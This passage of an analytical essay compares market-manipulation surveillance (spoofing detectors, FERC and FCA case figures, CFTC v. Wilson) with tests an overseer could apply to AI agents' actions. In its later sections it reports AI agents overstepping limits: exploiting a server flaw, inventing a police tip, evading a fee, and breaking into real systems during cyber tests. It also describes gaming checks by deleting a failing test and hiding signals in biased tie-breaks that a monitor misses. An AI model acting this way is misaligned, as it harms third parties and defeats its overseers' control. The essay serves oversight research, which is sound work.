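| Wait | 50% | – | 21.00 |
| Wait with a false order that moves the market | 40% | 10% | 20.70 |
| Wait with a false order that hardly moves the market | 49% | 10% | 21.06 |

Spoofing is profitable only if it lowers p, the chance of a rise, by enough to outweigh the risk of a fill. In this example, p has to fall by more than a quarter of q.

The full model estimates the price effect from the balance of the book. If B and A are the volumes on the buy and sell sides, with each price level weighted by its influence, a false sell order of size v changes the buy side's share to

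i(v) = B / (B + A + wv),

where w is the weight for the distance at which the spoofer places the order. The expected price change per share is μ(2i(v) − 1), where μ is the average rise when the book is entirely one-sided. In the invented spoof, i falls from 0.52 to 0.18 if all levels count equally, and the expected change goes from slightly positive to −0.64μ. If the false orders are far enough away to count half, it is only −0.46μ, but they are also less likely to fill. The model weighs this effect against the expected cost of a fill. It predicts that spoofing is most attractive when the book is evenly balanced, fills are unlikely and the spoofer wants to buy a lot compared with what is on offer.

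Tao and colleagues turn this into a detector by looking at the book just before each market order (an order to trade immediately at the best available price), because in their model the spoofer completes the scheme with one. They treat the episode as suspicious if the balance beforehand was closer to what a profit-seeking spoofer would have created than to what is normal for that market, and it then returned to normal. They fitted the method to data from the operator of the Toronto exchange. It needs no labels or trader identities, but it assumes a single spoofer and a market that recovers at once.

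Fabre and Challet replace the simple formula for the price effect with a neural network trained on detailed order data from cryptocurrency trading. The network takes summaries of recent orders over several time scales, including their size and distance from the best price, and outputs probabilities for the next price move. For each new limit order, they use the network to estimate how the order changes those probabilities, then calculate whether someone who wanted to trade in the opposite direction would have expected to gain by placing it. They found that models without order distance as an input fit the data poorly, which is another reason to distrust rules based on size alone. The network is small enough to run in real time.

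One study applied a detection method to all limit orders submitted between December 4 and 7, 2024, and found that 31 percent of the large ones could have spoofed the market. This doesn't show how many were spoofs, because a fund that honestly wants to sell a large holding also pushes the price down, so the method gives its order the same result as a spoofer's. Even if every real spoof was among the 31 percent, a large order in that group would be only about three times as likely to be a spoof as a large order picked at random, say 3 percent instead of 1 percent.

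The method is still a valuable complement to a dominance test. The dominance test checks whether an order was pointless under the stated goal of trading at a profit, which isn't enough to expose a spoofer who cancels for free. The cost method checks whether the order was worth placing under the suspected goal. An order that was pointless for an honest trader and lucrative for a spoofer is much more suspicious than one that was merely pointless. The method can also help clear a trader, because spoofing is a poor explanation for an order that would have lost a spoofer money, unless the trader misjudged the market.

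An investigator still has to find the target, because an order that could have lowered the price helps a trader only if they are buying.

### What the methods need from the records

All these methods need a full log of orders, including those that never traded. A list of completed trades would omit nearly everything a spoofer does, and the best bid and ask aren't enough either. Tuccella and colleagues mention an earlier neural network that failed to detect spoofing at all because it had only basic price and volume data.

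To link a false order to the small one that profits from it, an investigator also needs to know who placed each, which is often harder to find out. Tao and colleagues point out that market operators may see only which broker sent an order, and a spoofer can use several brokers and venues. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted in June 2026 that spreading a scheme over several accounts remained a prominent method. The Canadian filters would miss a scheme whose large and small orders came from different code numbers.

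Finally, the methods need repetition, since a single canceled order has too many possible innocent explanations.

An AI agent's logs can meet the first of these needs better than most market data can. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) recorded every order that language models attempted in a simulated market, including the rejected ones, and could replay each session exactly. An overseer who controls an agent's tools can keep a similar record of its purchases, emails or file changes.

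The overseer knows which agent acted, but this only partly solves the identity problem, because a company may run copies of the same agent for thousands of customers, each of whom sees only their own log. An office that overpays Alder for chairs once can't see that 900 other offices did the same. The target may not be in any of the logs, either. If the agent's vendor earns a commission from Alder, for example, the evidence is in the vendor's accounts.

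The clearest advantage of overseeing agents rather than traders is repetition. An overseer can give an agent the same task a thousand times, but nobody can put a trader back in the same market situation. The reruns aren't independent evidence about why the agent acts as it does, though. If it misreads Birch's price because of the page layout, it may misread it every time. Reruns on the identical page would establish that the agent reliably picks Alder, without making the reason any clearer.

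## How often market surveillance flags innocent traders

Regulators publish how many suspicious trades they follow up and how many cases they drop, but they seldom know how many flagged traders were innocent. FERC, the US energy regulator, gives one of the more detailed accounts. Its analysts search gas and electricity markets for the kind of uneconomic trading that Louis Dreyfus did at Velva.

### From screens to penalties at FERC

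Each month in fiscal 2025, which ended that September, FERC's staff ran 160 electricity screens and dashboards to look for unusual trading at more than 44,000 locations, according to FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025). Some screens flag virtual trades that lose money, and others flag trades that could raise the value of the trader's transmission rights. When a screen flags something, an analyst checks whether market conditions explain it, and they usually do. The staff record the cases that still look odd as surveillance reviews. If a review doesn't settle the matter, they open an inquiry and may contact the company. If they still suspect a violation, they refer the case to FERC's investigators.

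| Fiscal 2025 | Gas | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance reviews | 1,780 | 1,920 |
| Inquiries opened | 24 | 36 |
| Inquiries closed without referral | 22 | 21 |
| Referrals to investigators | 1 | 10 |
| Inquiries still open at year end | 4 | 5 |

Two of the 22 closed gas inquiries dated from the year before. Even allowing for those, the gas outcomes add up to one more than the number of inquiries, and FERC doesn't explain why.

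In the two markets together, about one review in 62 led to an inquiry and one in 336 to a referral. An electricity review was about nine times as likely as a gas review to end in a referral. Manipulation may be more common in electricity, or it may be easier to confirm because the six organized electricity markets send FERC about 39 gigabytes of data on bids, offers and results every day. The two teams may also differ in what they count as a review. The gas team's reviews ranged from low to high concern, so many were probably minor.

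These figures leave out the first stage. FERC stopped counting its screens' flags when it moved to dashboards with settings that analysts can adjust. Staff dismissed most of the gas flags before the review stage, so the share of all flags that led to a referral must be smaller than one in 336, but nobody outside FERC can calculate it.

FERC's investigators also get cases from market monitors, whistleblowers and companies that report themselves. In fiscal 2025 they opened 24 investigations, closed 17 without action and settled 11 for a total of about $36.6 million. Dividing the 11 settlements by the 3,700 reviews would not measure the screens' accuracy. An investigation can take years, so many of the settled cases began before 2025, and FERC also investigates matters unrelated to trading, such as power grid reliability.

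### Why innocent trades looked manipulative

FERC describes seven inquiries that its staff closed without a referral. In six of them, a company had made suspicious trades (the apparent trigger) while holding a position that could gain value from them (the apparent target). Four of the six had fairly clear explanations.

| What the staff saw | What they learned |
|---|---|
| A company sold gas at a western hub for less than others did, while holding contracts on a larger volume that gained if the price fell | It had also bought gas from producers and processors, and the contracts were a hedge for the whole amount |
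| A company sold gas cheaply for one weekend and added to a position that gained from low prices | A customer had returned unwanted gas at short notice, and an emergency at a storage site limited how much it could take |
| A company sold gas two months running at a cheap hub, while holding contracts that gained if a price index fell | A pipeline bottleneck kept it from selling the gas at a more expensive hub |
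| A company made virtual trades that could raise the value of its much larger transmission rights | The trades were part of a hedge for its contracts to buy power from generators |

Ledgerwood and Carpenter propose telling a hedge from a manipulation by comparing the size of the target with the size of the trigger. The test is sound, but the first company would have failed it because the staff could see only part of the company's gas. The third company sold at a low price because it could not reach the buyers who would have paid more. An analyst who listed the prices at every hub would have wrongly concluded that the company had turned down a better option.

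In the inquiry without a target, a power plant had received more top-up payments in a month than any other generator. Its offers for part of its output were nearly twice its reference level, the grid operator's benchmark for what the plant should charge. The staff learned that the plant was offering power at close to its actual cost, and that the benchmark was out of date because the plant's owner hadn't updated it.

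The staff had less evidence in an inquiry about Palo Verde, a power trading hub in Arizona. For one month, a company made a large share of the sales there, at a loss, while holding a much larger position that gained from low prices. The staff closed the case because the month was unusual for the company, its average price was close to the market's, there was little trading at the hub, and the timing of the trades didn't look suspicious. These facts make manipulation less likely, but they don't explain why the company sold at a loss. Someone who carefully manipulated the price once could have left similar records.

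### What a closed case proves

FERC gives three possible reasons for the 17 investigations it closed: there was no violation, there wasn't enough evidence to prove one, or there was a violation that didn't deserve a penalty. It doesn't say how many cases fell under each, so anywhere from none to all 17 could be false positives, meaning flags raised on innocent traders.

FERC can also reconsider a case it has closed. In 2019 it closed an investigation into the power company Dynegy's bidding in a 2015 auction for generating capacity, without finding a violation. After an appeals court told FERC to explain its reasoning, FERC's staff reexamined the case and concluded that Dynegy had manipulated the price. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Office of Enforcement*, FERC ordered a hearing in the case nearly a decade after the auction. Anyone counting closed investigations in 2020 would have counted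 Dynegy as cleared.

A refunded penalty doesn't always mean the trader was innocent. RTO Insider reports that FERC returned $13.6 million to BP in the case about Houston gas prices after Hurricane Ike. The appeals court had upheld the finding of manipulation but objected that some of the trades were outside FERC's jurisdiction.

Surveillance figures also don't show how many manipulators the screens missed. FERC would have reported the same 11 referrals whether there were 11 manipulators that year or 1,100. To estimate how many it missed, it would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged trades as thoroughly as the flagged ones. The sample would have to be large, because if one trade in 1,000 were manipulative, 5,000 trades would include only about five manipulative ones.

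### Suspicious reports in the UK

British trading firms do much of the first screening. They must send the FCA, the UK regulator, a suspicious transaction and order report when they have reasonable grounds to suspect market abuse. The FCA received 3,806 of these reports in 2025. Most concerned insider dealing (trading on confidential information), and 679 concerned manipulation.

The reports aren't all independent. Firms sent 43 reports of manipulation in commodity markets in November 2025, while the other months averaged 11. Several firms may have reported the same event, or one firm may have changed its software. Either could multiply the reports even if the number of manipulators stayed the same.

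The FCA rarely publishes the outcomes of the reports, but its *Freedom of Information* (2020) gives them for reports received between March and mid-July 2020. March is the most informative month because the FCA had had the most time to deal with that month's reports.

| Outcome by July 16, 2020 | Reports received in March |
|---|---|
| Closed after a first check | 154 |
| Passed to a foreign regulator | 146 |
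| First check unfinished | 6 |
| Closed after a further review | 5 |
| Further review unfinished | 26 |
| Investigation opened | 2 |
| Total | 339 |

Just under half of the reports had ended without action in Britain, and two had led to an investigation. Some of the other 337 may also have been justified, since almost as many went to foreign regulators as the FCA closed at the first check, and what those regulators did with them is unknown. The reports also cover insider dealing, and March 2020 was an exceptional month because markets crashed in the pandemic.

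The FCA had 71 further reviews open on September 30, 2025, according to its *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025). It took an average of 80 days to finish with a report in 2024, down from 122 in 2022. It doesn't record how many hours its staff spend on each one, so the staff time spent looking into innocent traders is also unknown.

Some cases are neither clear manipulation nor false alarms. Financial Institutions News reports that FCA surveillance found badly designed trading algorithms at one firm and a trader who may have been spoofing at another. The first firm corrected its algorithms, and the second gave its staff more training. The algorithms were a real problem that the FCA was right to find, even if nobody intended any harm.

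Later in the enforcement process, the share of cases that end in action depends heavily on which cases the regulator takes. The FCA closed 81 enforcement cases of all kinds in the year to March 2025 and acted in 42 percent of them. The next year it closed 36 and acted in 56 percent, according to Linklaters, which says the agency now reserves full investigations for the most serious cases. Being more selective could raise that share even if the FCA were no better at telling the guilty from the innocent.

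Compliance software vendors often say that 95 percent of alerts are false. They usually mean money-laundering alerts, and the figure helps them sell products that promise fewer false alerts. Neither FERC nor the FCA publishes a count of raw alerts with their outcomes, so their figures can't confirm or refute the claim for market manipulation.

PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* describes 41,743 notices that prosecutors sent back to Germany's financial intelligence unit, which collects reports of suspected money laundering. About 96 percent of the notices were about cases the prosecutors had discontinued. This figure can't be a false-alarm rate for banks' software, because the cases had already passed several checks. The unit also points out that its information often helps investigators pursue the underlying crime even when the money laundering case is dropped.

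### CFTC v. Wilson

In one American case, a regulator took a firm to trial over bids that looked irrational because the regulator had misjudged what the firm was bidding for. In 2010 DRW, a Chicago trading firm founded by Donald Wilson, built a large position in a new futures contract based on interest rate swaps. In these swaps, one party pays a fixed interest rate on an agreed sum and receives a rate that moves with the market. DRW held the fixed-paying side, so it gained when interest rates rose.

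The exchange set an official price for the contract every afternoon, and whichever side had lost since the day before paid the other in cash. The contract hardly traded, so the exchange normally based this price on the rates for ordinary swaps, but it took into account any electronic bids posted during a 15-minute window. Between January and August 2011, DRW posted more than 1,000 bids in the window, offering to pay a higher fixed rate than on comparable swaps. Nobody accepted the bids, but they raised the official price, which brought DRW cash on the contracts it already held.

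The CFTC sued Wilson and DRW for manipulation in 2013, alleging that they had gained at least $20 million. The case seemed to have every element of the uneconomic-trading framework: bids that were too high, a position that gained from them and an official price that linked the two.

However, the contract was worth more than an ordinary swap. To use invented figures, suppose interest rates are at 3 percent and equally likely to rise or fall by one point.

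| Interest rates | Cash payment | Interest on that cash over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rise to 4% | DRW receives $100,000 | DRW earns $4,000 |
| Fall to 2% | DRW pays $100,000 | DRW pays $2,000 to borrow it |

The two cash payments cancel out on average, but the interest on them doesn't. DRW receives cash when it can invest at a high rate and pays cash when it can borrow at a low one, which leaves it $1,000 better off on average, an advantage called the convexity effect. In an ordinary swap, a party that receives cash as security pays interest on it to the other party, which removes the advantage. Someone paying the fixed rate should therefore accept a higher rate on the futures contract than on the swap. DRW worked this out before the exchange or the traders on the other side did.

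Judge Richard Sullivan tried the case without a jury and ruled for DRW in November 2018, writing that "it is not illegal to be smarter than your counterparties in a swap transaction." The CFTC had to prove that DRW caused an artificial price and intended to do so, and Sullivan found that it had proved neither. The CFTC had not shown what the contract was really worth, and he considered it circular to call the price artificial because DRW's bids had influenced it. He also found that DRW wanted to trade at the prices it posted. Its bids were open to anyone, and it expected to profit if someone accepted them.

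DRW knew that its bids would raise the official price, and it placed them in the window when they would count. Sullivan didn't think this was enough to prove manipulation, which requires an intent to move a price away from the right level. A trader who believes that a price is too low may try to raise it toward that level.

The CFTC miscalculated the payoffs by valuing the contract as if it were a swap, so every bid above the swap rate looked like an offer to overpay. Once the interest on the daily payments is included, the same bids are attempts to buy the contract at a discount. More data on DRW's bids would not have corrected this error and might have made the CFTC more confident, because DRW made such bids more than 1,000 times.

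Fill rates could also have misled an investigator. None of DRW's bids in the window filled, a lower share than the 0.08 percent of Michael Coscia's large orders that filled in Chicago. Coscia's software withdrew his orders before they could fill, whereas no one wanted to sell to DRW at the prices it bid.

Others could check DRW's explanation, so accepting it does not mean that any trader could escape by claiming to know a secret about a contract's value. The convexity effect follows from the contract's published terms, and economists had described it in other futures contracts long before. An explanation that depends on a private hunch about tomorrow's price is much harder to test.

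### Spoofing prosecutions that failed

American prosecutors have also lost spoofing cases, but those losses seldom show whether the order data had misled them. In 2018, a Connecticut jury acquitted Andre Flotron, a former precious metals trader at the Swiss bank UBS, of conspiracy. The judge had already dismissed the charges that he had committed spoofing and fraud himself, because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district. Conspiracy requires an agreement with someone else, so the jurors could have acquitted Flotron even if they believed he had spoofed.

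Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer in Chicago, wrote trading software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. One function kept moving Sarao's orders to the back of the queue at their price, which made them less likely to fill. That makes little sense for someone who wants to trade. The function was good evidence of what Sarao was doing, but prosecutors had to prove that Thakkar shared his purpose. Sarao testified at the trial in 2019 and didn't describe any agreement between them to spoof. The judge threw out the conspiracy charge for lack of evidence. The jury deadlocked on the other two charges, with ten of the twelve jurors in favor of acquittal, and prosecutors dropped the case.

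Jeffrey Ruffo, a JPMorgan salesman, stood trial with Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak in 2022. The jury acquitted him and convicted the two traders. Like Thakkar, he hadn't placed the orders, so the case against him depended on what he knew about other people's trading.

These acquittals are therefore a poor measure of how often statistical evidence points to an innocent trader. Convictions are no better, since prosecutors usually choose cases in which they also have messages or witnesses. Coscia's lawyers complained that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders, but prosecutors have charged hardly any of them. If detection software flagged all of these traders, its errors would appear in a compliance department's files, not in court records.

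### The base-rate calculation

The base rate of manipulation is the share of all trading that is manipulative. If it is low, even a good screen will mostly flag innocent traders. Suppose a screen catches 90 percent of manipulative episodes and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 episodes.

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
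|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The screen is the same in every row. As manipulation gets rarer, there are fewer manipulators to catch but almost as many innocent traders to flag by mistake. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f),

where b is the base rate, d the share of manipulative episodes that the screen catches and f the share of innocent ones that it flags. When manipulation is rare, more than half of the flags are correct only if f is less than about b × d. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, this screen would have to flag fewer than about 1 in 1,100 innocent episodes, instead of 1 in 100.

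Even a tiny error rate can produce many false flags because the volume of trading data is so large. British firms send the FCA more than 100 million order reports a day, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA update on market abuse and manipulation* (2022). A program that wrongly flagged one report in a million would produce 100 false flags a day, or about 25,000 in a year of 250 trading days, which is about 37 times the number of manipulation reports that firms sent in 2025.

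Published spoofing detectors would be right less often when they flag an order if manipulation were rarer than in their tests. In Lin and Yang's test, 5 percent of the orders were manipulated, and 40 percent of the orders flagged by the best version of the detector were manipulated. Those results imply that it wrongly flagged about 7.5 percent of normal orders. If only one order in 1,000 were manipulated and its error rates stayed the same, about 1.3 percent of its flags would be correct.

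Nobody knows which row of the table describes a real market, because the base rate includes manipulators whom no one has caught. An overseer of AI agents likewise doesn't know how many of them have hidden objectives. How much this matters depends on how the overseer responds to a flag. If 8 percent of flags are correct, each one is worth checking against other market data, as FERC's staff do before they contact any company, but fining everyone the screen flags would be unjust.

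A second test can make flags much more accurate if its errors are unrelated to the first test's. In the row with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, suppose an investigator checks each flagged trader for a position that gained from the suspicious trades. If 90 percent of the flagged manipulators and 5 percent of the flagged innocent traders have one, 81 manipulators and about 50 innocent traders remain, and the share of correct flags rises from 8 to 62 percent.

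But innocent traders who fail the first test may be more likely than others to fail the second. A company with a lot of gas to sell may have to accept a low price, and it has good reason to hedge. If half of the innocent traders who fail the first test are hedgers like this, about 500 of them remain flagged after the second, and only 14 percent of the flags are correct. Six of FERC's seven closed inquiries involved both a suspicious trade and a position that gained from it, as did the case against DRW.

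## Scoring an AI agent's actions against its stated goal

The CFTC lost its case against DRW because it valued the firm's bids wrongly, even though nobody disputed that DRW wanted to make money. An AI agent's goal is harder to specify, because the task, the instructions from several parties, the limits on how the agent may work and general values such as honesty can't be measured in a common unit. An overseer has to decide which of these count, and how, before asking whether the agent had a better option.

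### Several goals at once

When an agent has several goals, an action is dominated if some alternative does at least as well on every goal in every state of the world, and better on at least one goal in at least one state. To check this, an overseer can give the payoff table a column for each combination of a goal and a state. The overseer doesn't need to know how much each goal matters, because the alternative scores higher overall under any weights, as long as every goal counts for something and every state is possible.

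The drawback is that each extra goal can keep an action from being dominated. If only price counts, buying chairs from Alder at $52 is dominated by buying them from Birch at $47. But buying from Alder is not dominated if the office also wants to deal with few suppliers and already buys its desks there. An added goal can make an action dominated only by breaking a tie. For example, if Alder and Birch charge the same, adding a goal of fast delivery makes buying from the slower one dominated.

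The more goals there are, the less likely an alternative is to beat the chosen action on all of them. Suppose there are five goals, and an option's score on one tells us nothing about its score on another. Any given alternative then has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the chosen action on one goal, but only a 1 in 32 chance of beating it on all five.

| Number of goals | Average number of dominated options out of ten |
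|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.9 |

More options are dominated when goals tend to go together, as speed and low compute use do, than when they conflict.

An overseer can combine an agent's goals into a single payoff by fixing exchange rates between them, say $10 for each hour of delay. More actions then become dominated, but the overseer will also flag some agents that weighed the goals differently in a way their instructions allowed.

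Vague goals are a bigger problem, because if an agent's goals include "be careful", almost any waste of time or money can pass as extra care. An overseer could count only goals written down before the agent acted, much as FERC made Louis Dreyfus log its reason for each virtual trade.

### Limits on what the agent may do

Some instructions are limits rather than goals to weigh against others. "Never publish customer data" rules out any action that would publish it. An agent that breaks such a limit has done something wrong whether or not the action was dominated. A forbidden option also can't serve as the better alternative that makes another action dominated, so Birch doesn't count if it isn't on the developer's list of approved sellers.

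Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that anyone testing its models for hacking ability state in every prompt which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope, and phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An agent that has been told only that going online is impossible has no guidance if that turns out to be false, whereas the instruction makes clear that going online is bad.

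This happened in tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. An overseer could fault those actions under Claude's general values, but not under the statement about internet access, because that statement was not a prohibition.

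### A coding agent and a tax fault

Suppose a shop's website charges some customers sales tax twice, and the owner tells a coding agent to fix the fault as cheaply as possible. The fault may have one cause, a wrong line on the checkout page, or a second one in the older tax code behind it. The agent has five options:

- Correct the line for $5 in computing costs, which works only if there is one cause.
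- Rewrite all the tax code, including that line, for $40, which works either way.
- Spend $10 to find out how many causes there are, then correct the line or rewrite the code.
- Install a tax service from an outside firm, TaxCo, for $60, which also works either way.
- Delete the automatic test that reports the fault, for $1.

If the fault survives, the shop loses $200 before somebody notices.

| Action | Total cost if one cause | Total cost if two causes |
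|---|---|---|
| Correct the line | $5 | $205 |
| Rewrite the tax code | $40 | $40 |
| Investigate, then choose | $15 | $50 |
| Install TaxCo | $60 | $60 |
| Delete the test | $201 | $201 |

Installing TaxCo is strictly dominated because rewriting the code costs $20 less in both states. Deleting the test is also strictly dominated, but only because the table includes the $200. An overseer who counted only the computing costs and checked only that the test no longer reported a failure would rank deletion first.

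If the agent rewrites the tax code and the fault turns out to have had one cause, it has spent $40 on a problem it could have fixed for $5. But rewriting at once has the lowest average cost for an agent that thinks the chance of two causes is above 71 percent. Between 6 and 71 percent it should investigate, and below 6 percent it should just correct the line. If nothing in the agent's records supports a belief above 71 percent, the rewrite is unexplained, but it isn't dominated. An agent that investigated and then rewrote the code would have spent $50 on a rewrite it could have had for $40. Like the CEO's abandoned project, that sequence looks dominated but isn't, because the investigation could have saved money.

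The verdict on TaxCo depends on several things that aren't in the owner's request, including which options the agent had. Suppose the developer has told the agent to change only the checkout page, and TaxCo's service plugs into that page. The agent then can't rewrite the tax code, so if it investigates and finds two causes, it has to install TaxCo anyway, for a total of $70. Installing TaxCo at once is now the best choice for an agent that thinks two causes are more than 82 percent likely. The developer's instruction, which the owner may never have seen, changes the action from dominated to unexplained.

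The agent's abilities limit its options in the same way. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that uses controlled tests to measure what a model can do, then works out the best behavior for a model with those abilities. If this agent usually fails at large rewrites in such tests, the table shouldn't list a working rewrite for $40.

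The overseer also has to judge the action by what the agent knew at the time. If the agent thought the rewrite might cost $80, the overseer has to add a column to the table for that case, in which TaxCo is cheaper. The agent might have been able to get a reliable estimate first, but if the estimate cost $25, the total with a $40 rewrite would be $65, which is more than TaxCo charges. An overseer who ignores the cost of getting information will flag the agent for not looking hard enough, even when looking would have cost more than it saved.

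Finally, suppose the owner has also asked for a site that needs little upkeep, and TaxCo updates its tax rates automatically. TaxCo is better on upkeep and worse on price, so it isn't dominated, and it wouldn't be even at $6,000. To object to the agent choosing TaxCo at that price, the overseer needs at least a rough idea of what easier upkeep is worth to the owner.

### How much a hidden objective can cost the task

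Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give a formula for an agent that has another objective besides its task. They study debates in which AI systems argue before a verifier too weak to settle the question alone. In simplified notation, the agent's total payoff from an action a is

U(a) = Φ(a) + λΨ(a),

where Φ is the task payoff, Ψ is the payoff for the other objective, which they call latent, and λ is the weight on it. A hidden objective is one kind of latent objective.

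The formula implies a limit on how much the agent will sacrifice. If it chooses a when b was available, then U(a) must be at least as large as U(b). Rearranging gives

Φ(b) − Φ(a) ≤ λ(Ψ(a) − Ψ(b)).

The left side is the task payoff that the agent gives up, and the right side is the weight times its latent gain. When the agent is uncertain, both sides are averages under its own beliefs. Ledgerwood and Carpenter's condition for a profitable manipulation has the same form, comparing the loss on the trigger with the gain on the target.

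Suppose the coding agent gets a latent payoff of 1 from installing TaxCo and 0 from anything else. With all five options open, TaxCo costs at least $20 more than the best alternative, so the agent will install it only if λ is at least $20. If the agent thinks one cause is as likely as two, investigating costs $32.50 on average and λ must be at least $27.50. The size of the sacrifice is therefore a lower bound on the strength of the hidden objective. An agent with a λ of $5 also favors TaxCo, but at these prices it behaves the same as an agent that doesn't.

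An agent that uses its hidden objective only to break ties always picks one of the actions with the highest average task payoff under its own beliefs. A strictly dominated action is never among them, so checking for dominated actions can't detect this agent, just as it can't detect a spoofer who cancels orders for free.

Overseers often create ties by scoring coarsely. In the debates that Holland and colleagues model, a debater gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing, so all winning arguments tie. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants to spread the idea that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can win with accurate evidence chosen to suggest that neglected maintenance was the cause. They also consider an agent that only has to keep its task performance above some threshold. For instance, if the shop's owner accepts any repair under $75, the agent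 can spend the extra $20 on TaxCo and still pass the check.

### Patterns among ties

Repeatedly breaking ties in the same direction leaves a pattern, even if no single choice looks wrong. Holland and colleagues give the example of a program that has to find any one of several marked entries in a long list. If the program searches one half of the list slightly more often, it will return more answers from that half, and it can use this bias to signal yes or no without ever giving a wrong answer.

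An observer needs many cases to rule out luck, as with the companies that pulled back. If the bias raises the second half's share of the answers from 50 to 60 percent, the change is hard to see in 20 answers but unmistakable in 1,000.

Holland and colleagues propose a check of this kind for debates. In their model, a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and its opponent can challenge any report that is off by at least 1/(4d), where d sets the required accuracy. A debater can shade every report by less than that and still win about as often, while the hidden information it conveys adds up over the rounds. They therefore let the opponent also challenge the average error over the last N reports, with a lower threshold of 1/(4d√N), which for 100 reports is a tenth of the single-report threshold. The threshold can be lower because honest errors tend to cancel out in the average, while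 a steady bias remains.

In an idealized debate, a debater whose claim is true provably still wins at least 60 percent of the time if it reports honestly. If it distorts its reports by four times the new threshold or more, it wins at most once in 150 debates. This is a theorem, not a test on language models, and the verifier has to do extra work to check the longer record.

The check works because the verifier can find out what an honest report would have been. Most ties have no such benchmark. Suppose Alder and Birch charge the same for identical chairs, and a purchasing agent picks Alder 70 times out of 100. Someone tossing a coin would pick Alder at least that often about once in 25,000 tries, so the agent almost certainly isn't tossing a coin, but nobody told it to. Perhaps Alder comes first in the search results and the agent tends to take the first offer, which is a fine way to choose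 between equal offers.

A pattern among ties is therefore weaker evidence than a sacrifice, which shows that the agent did worse than it could have on the stated goal. The pattern shows only that something the goal doesn't mention affected the choice. That can still matter to people outside the office. If the same agent buys for thousands of offices, its habit could put Birch out of business without costing the offices anything extra at the time.

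### Harm that serves the task

A dominance test also misses harmful actions that help the agent do its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behavior on real websites and servers:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted
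- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages

In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), the cases involved a university's server, a police tip form for which Claude made up the tip, and an unpaid fee for a state agency's database.

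To see how a dominance test would treat the unpaid fee, suppose a user asks an agent for records from a database that charges $30, and the user would approve the fee if asked.

| Action | Gets the records | Cost to the user | Respects the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get around the fee | Yes | $0 | No |
| Ask the user to approve the fee | Yes | $30 | Yes |
| Stop and report the problem | No | $0 | Yes |

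An overseer who scored only the records and the cost would find that avoiding the fee dominates both of the other actions. The test would clear the agent that avoided the fee and flag the one that stopped. Adding respect for the fee as a third goal protects the agent that stopped, but it doesn't flag the agent that avoided it, because no alternative gets the records for free and also respects the fee. The overseer has to treat the fee as a limit, and then a log of the agent's requests is enough to show the violation without the dominance test.

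Anthropic found most of its cases by reviewing transcripts and says their real-world impact was minimal. As Rijo points out, Anthropic didn't publish how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders can't calculate how often Claude behaves this way. It also withheld some details to protect the organizations involved, which makes it hard to reconstruct Claude's options in each case.

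More serious incidents earlier in 2026 have the same structure. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes another test in which a model couldn't reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into a real company's application, but stopped after determining that the account it had reached was unrelated to the exercise.

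Axios concluded that the models had stayed focused on their assigned tests instead of pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic gave a similar preliminary explanation in August, attributing the behavior to a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task and to motivated reasoning about whether the systems were real. If this is right, an overseer would have found no action that sacrificed the task. Anthropic also warns that agents often look for other routes when a task can't be completed as intended. In that case, every permitted action scores zero on the task, so any forbidden action that might succeed looks better.

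A hidden objective can also coincide with the task most of the time. In an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where models could earn rewards by cheating. The resulting model was strongly driven to get high scores, and in simulations it broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get them. On an ordinary task, though, doing the task well earns a high score, so Φ and Ψ rise together and the agent gives up nothing by pursuing both.

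### Whether an agent has goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can objectively measure whether a system has a particular goal. They examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that its behavior matches what we would predict if it were optimizing for that goal. A mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the score describes how well a model fits the mouse's behavior, rather than a property of the mouse.

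One of their reasons is that people can always describe a goal more finely. A tennis player who wins quickly may want to win, or to win in under an hour. An agent that keeps installing TaxCo may favor TaxCo, outside services in general, or anything that plugs into the checkout page. It is also harder to identify a goal when several actions serve it equally well. If the maze contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, wandering at random reaches it as well as any other strategy.

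An agent's actions are even harder to interpret when other agents are involved. When two mice compete for the cheese, one that walks away from it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse expects of the other, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

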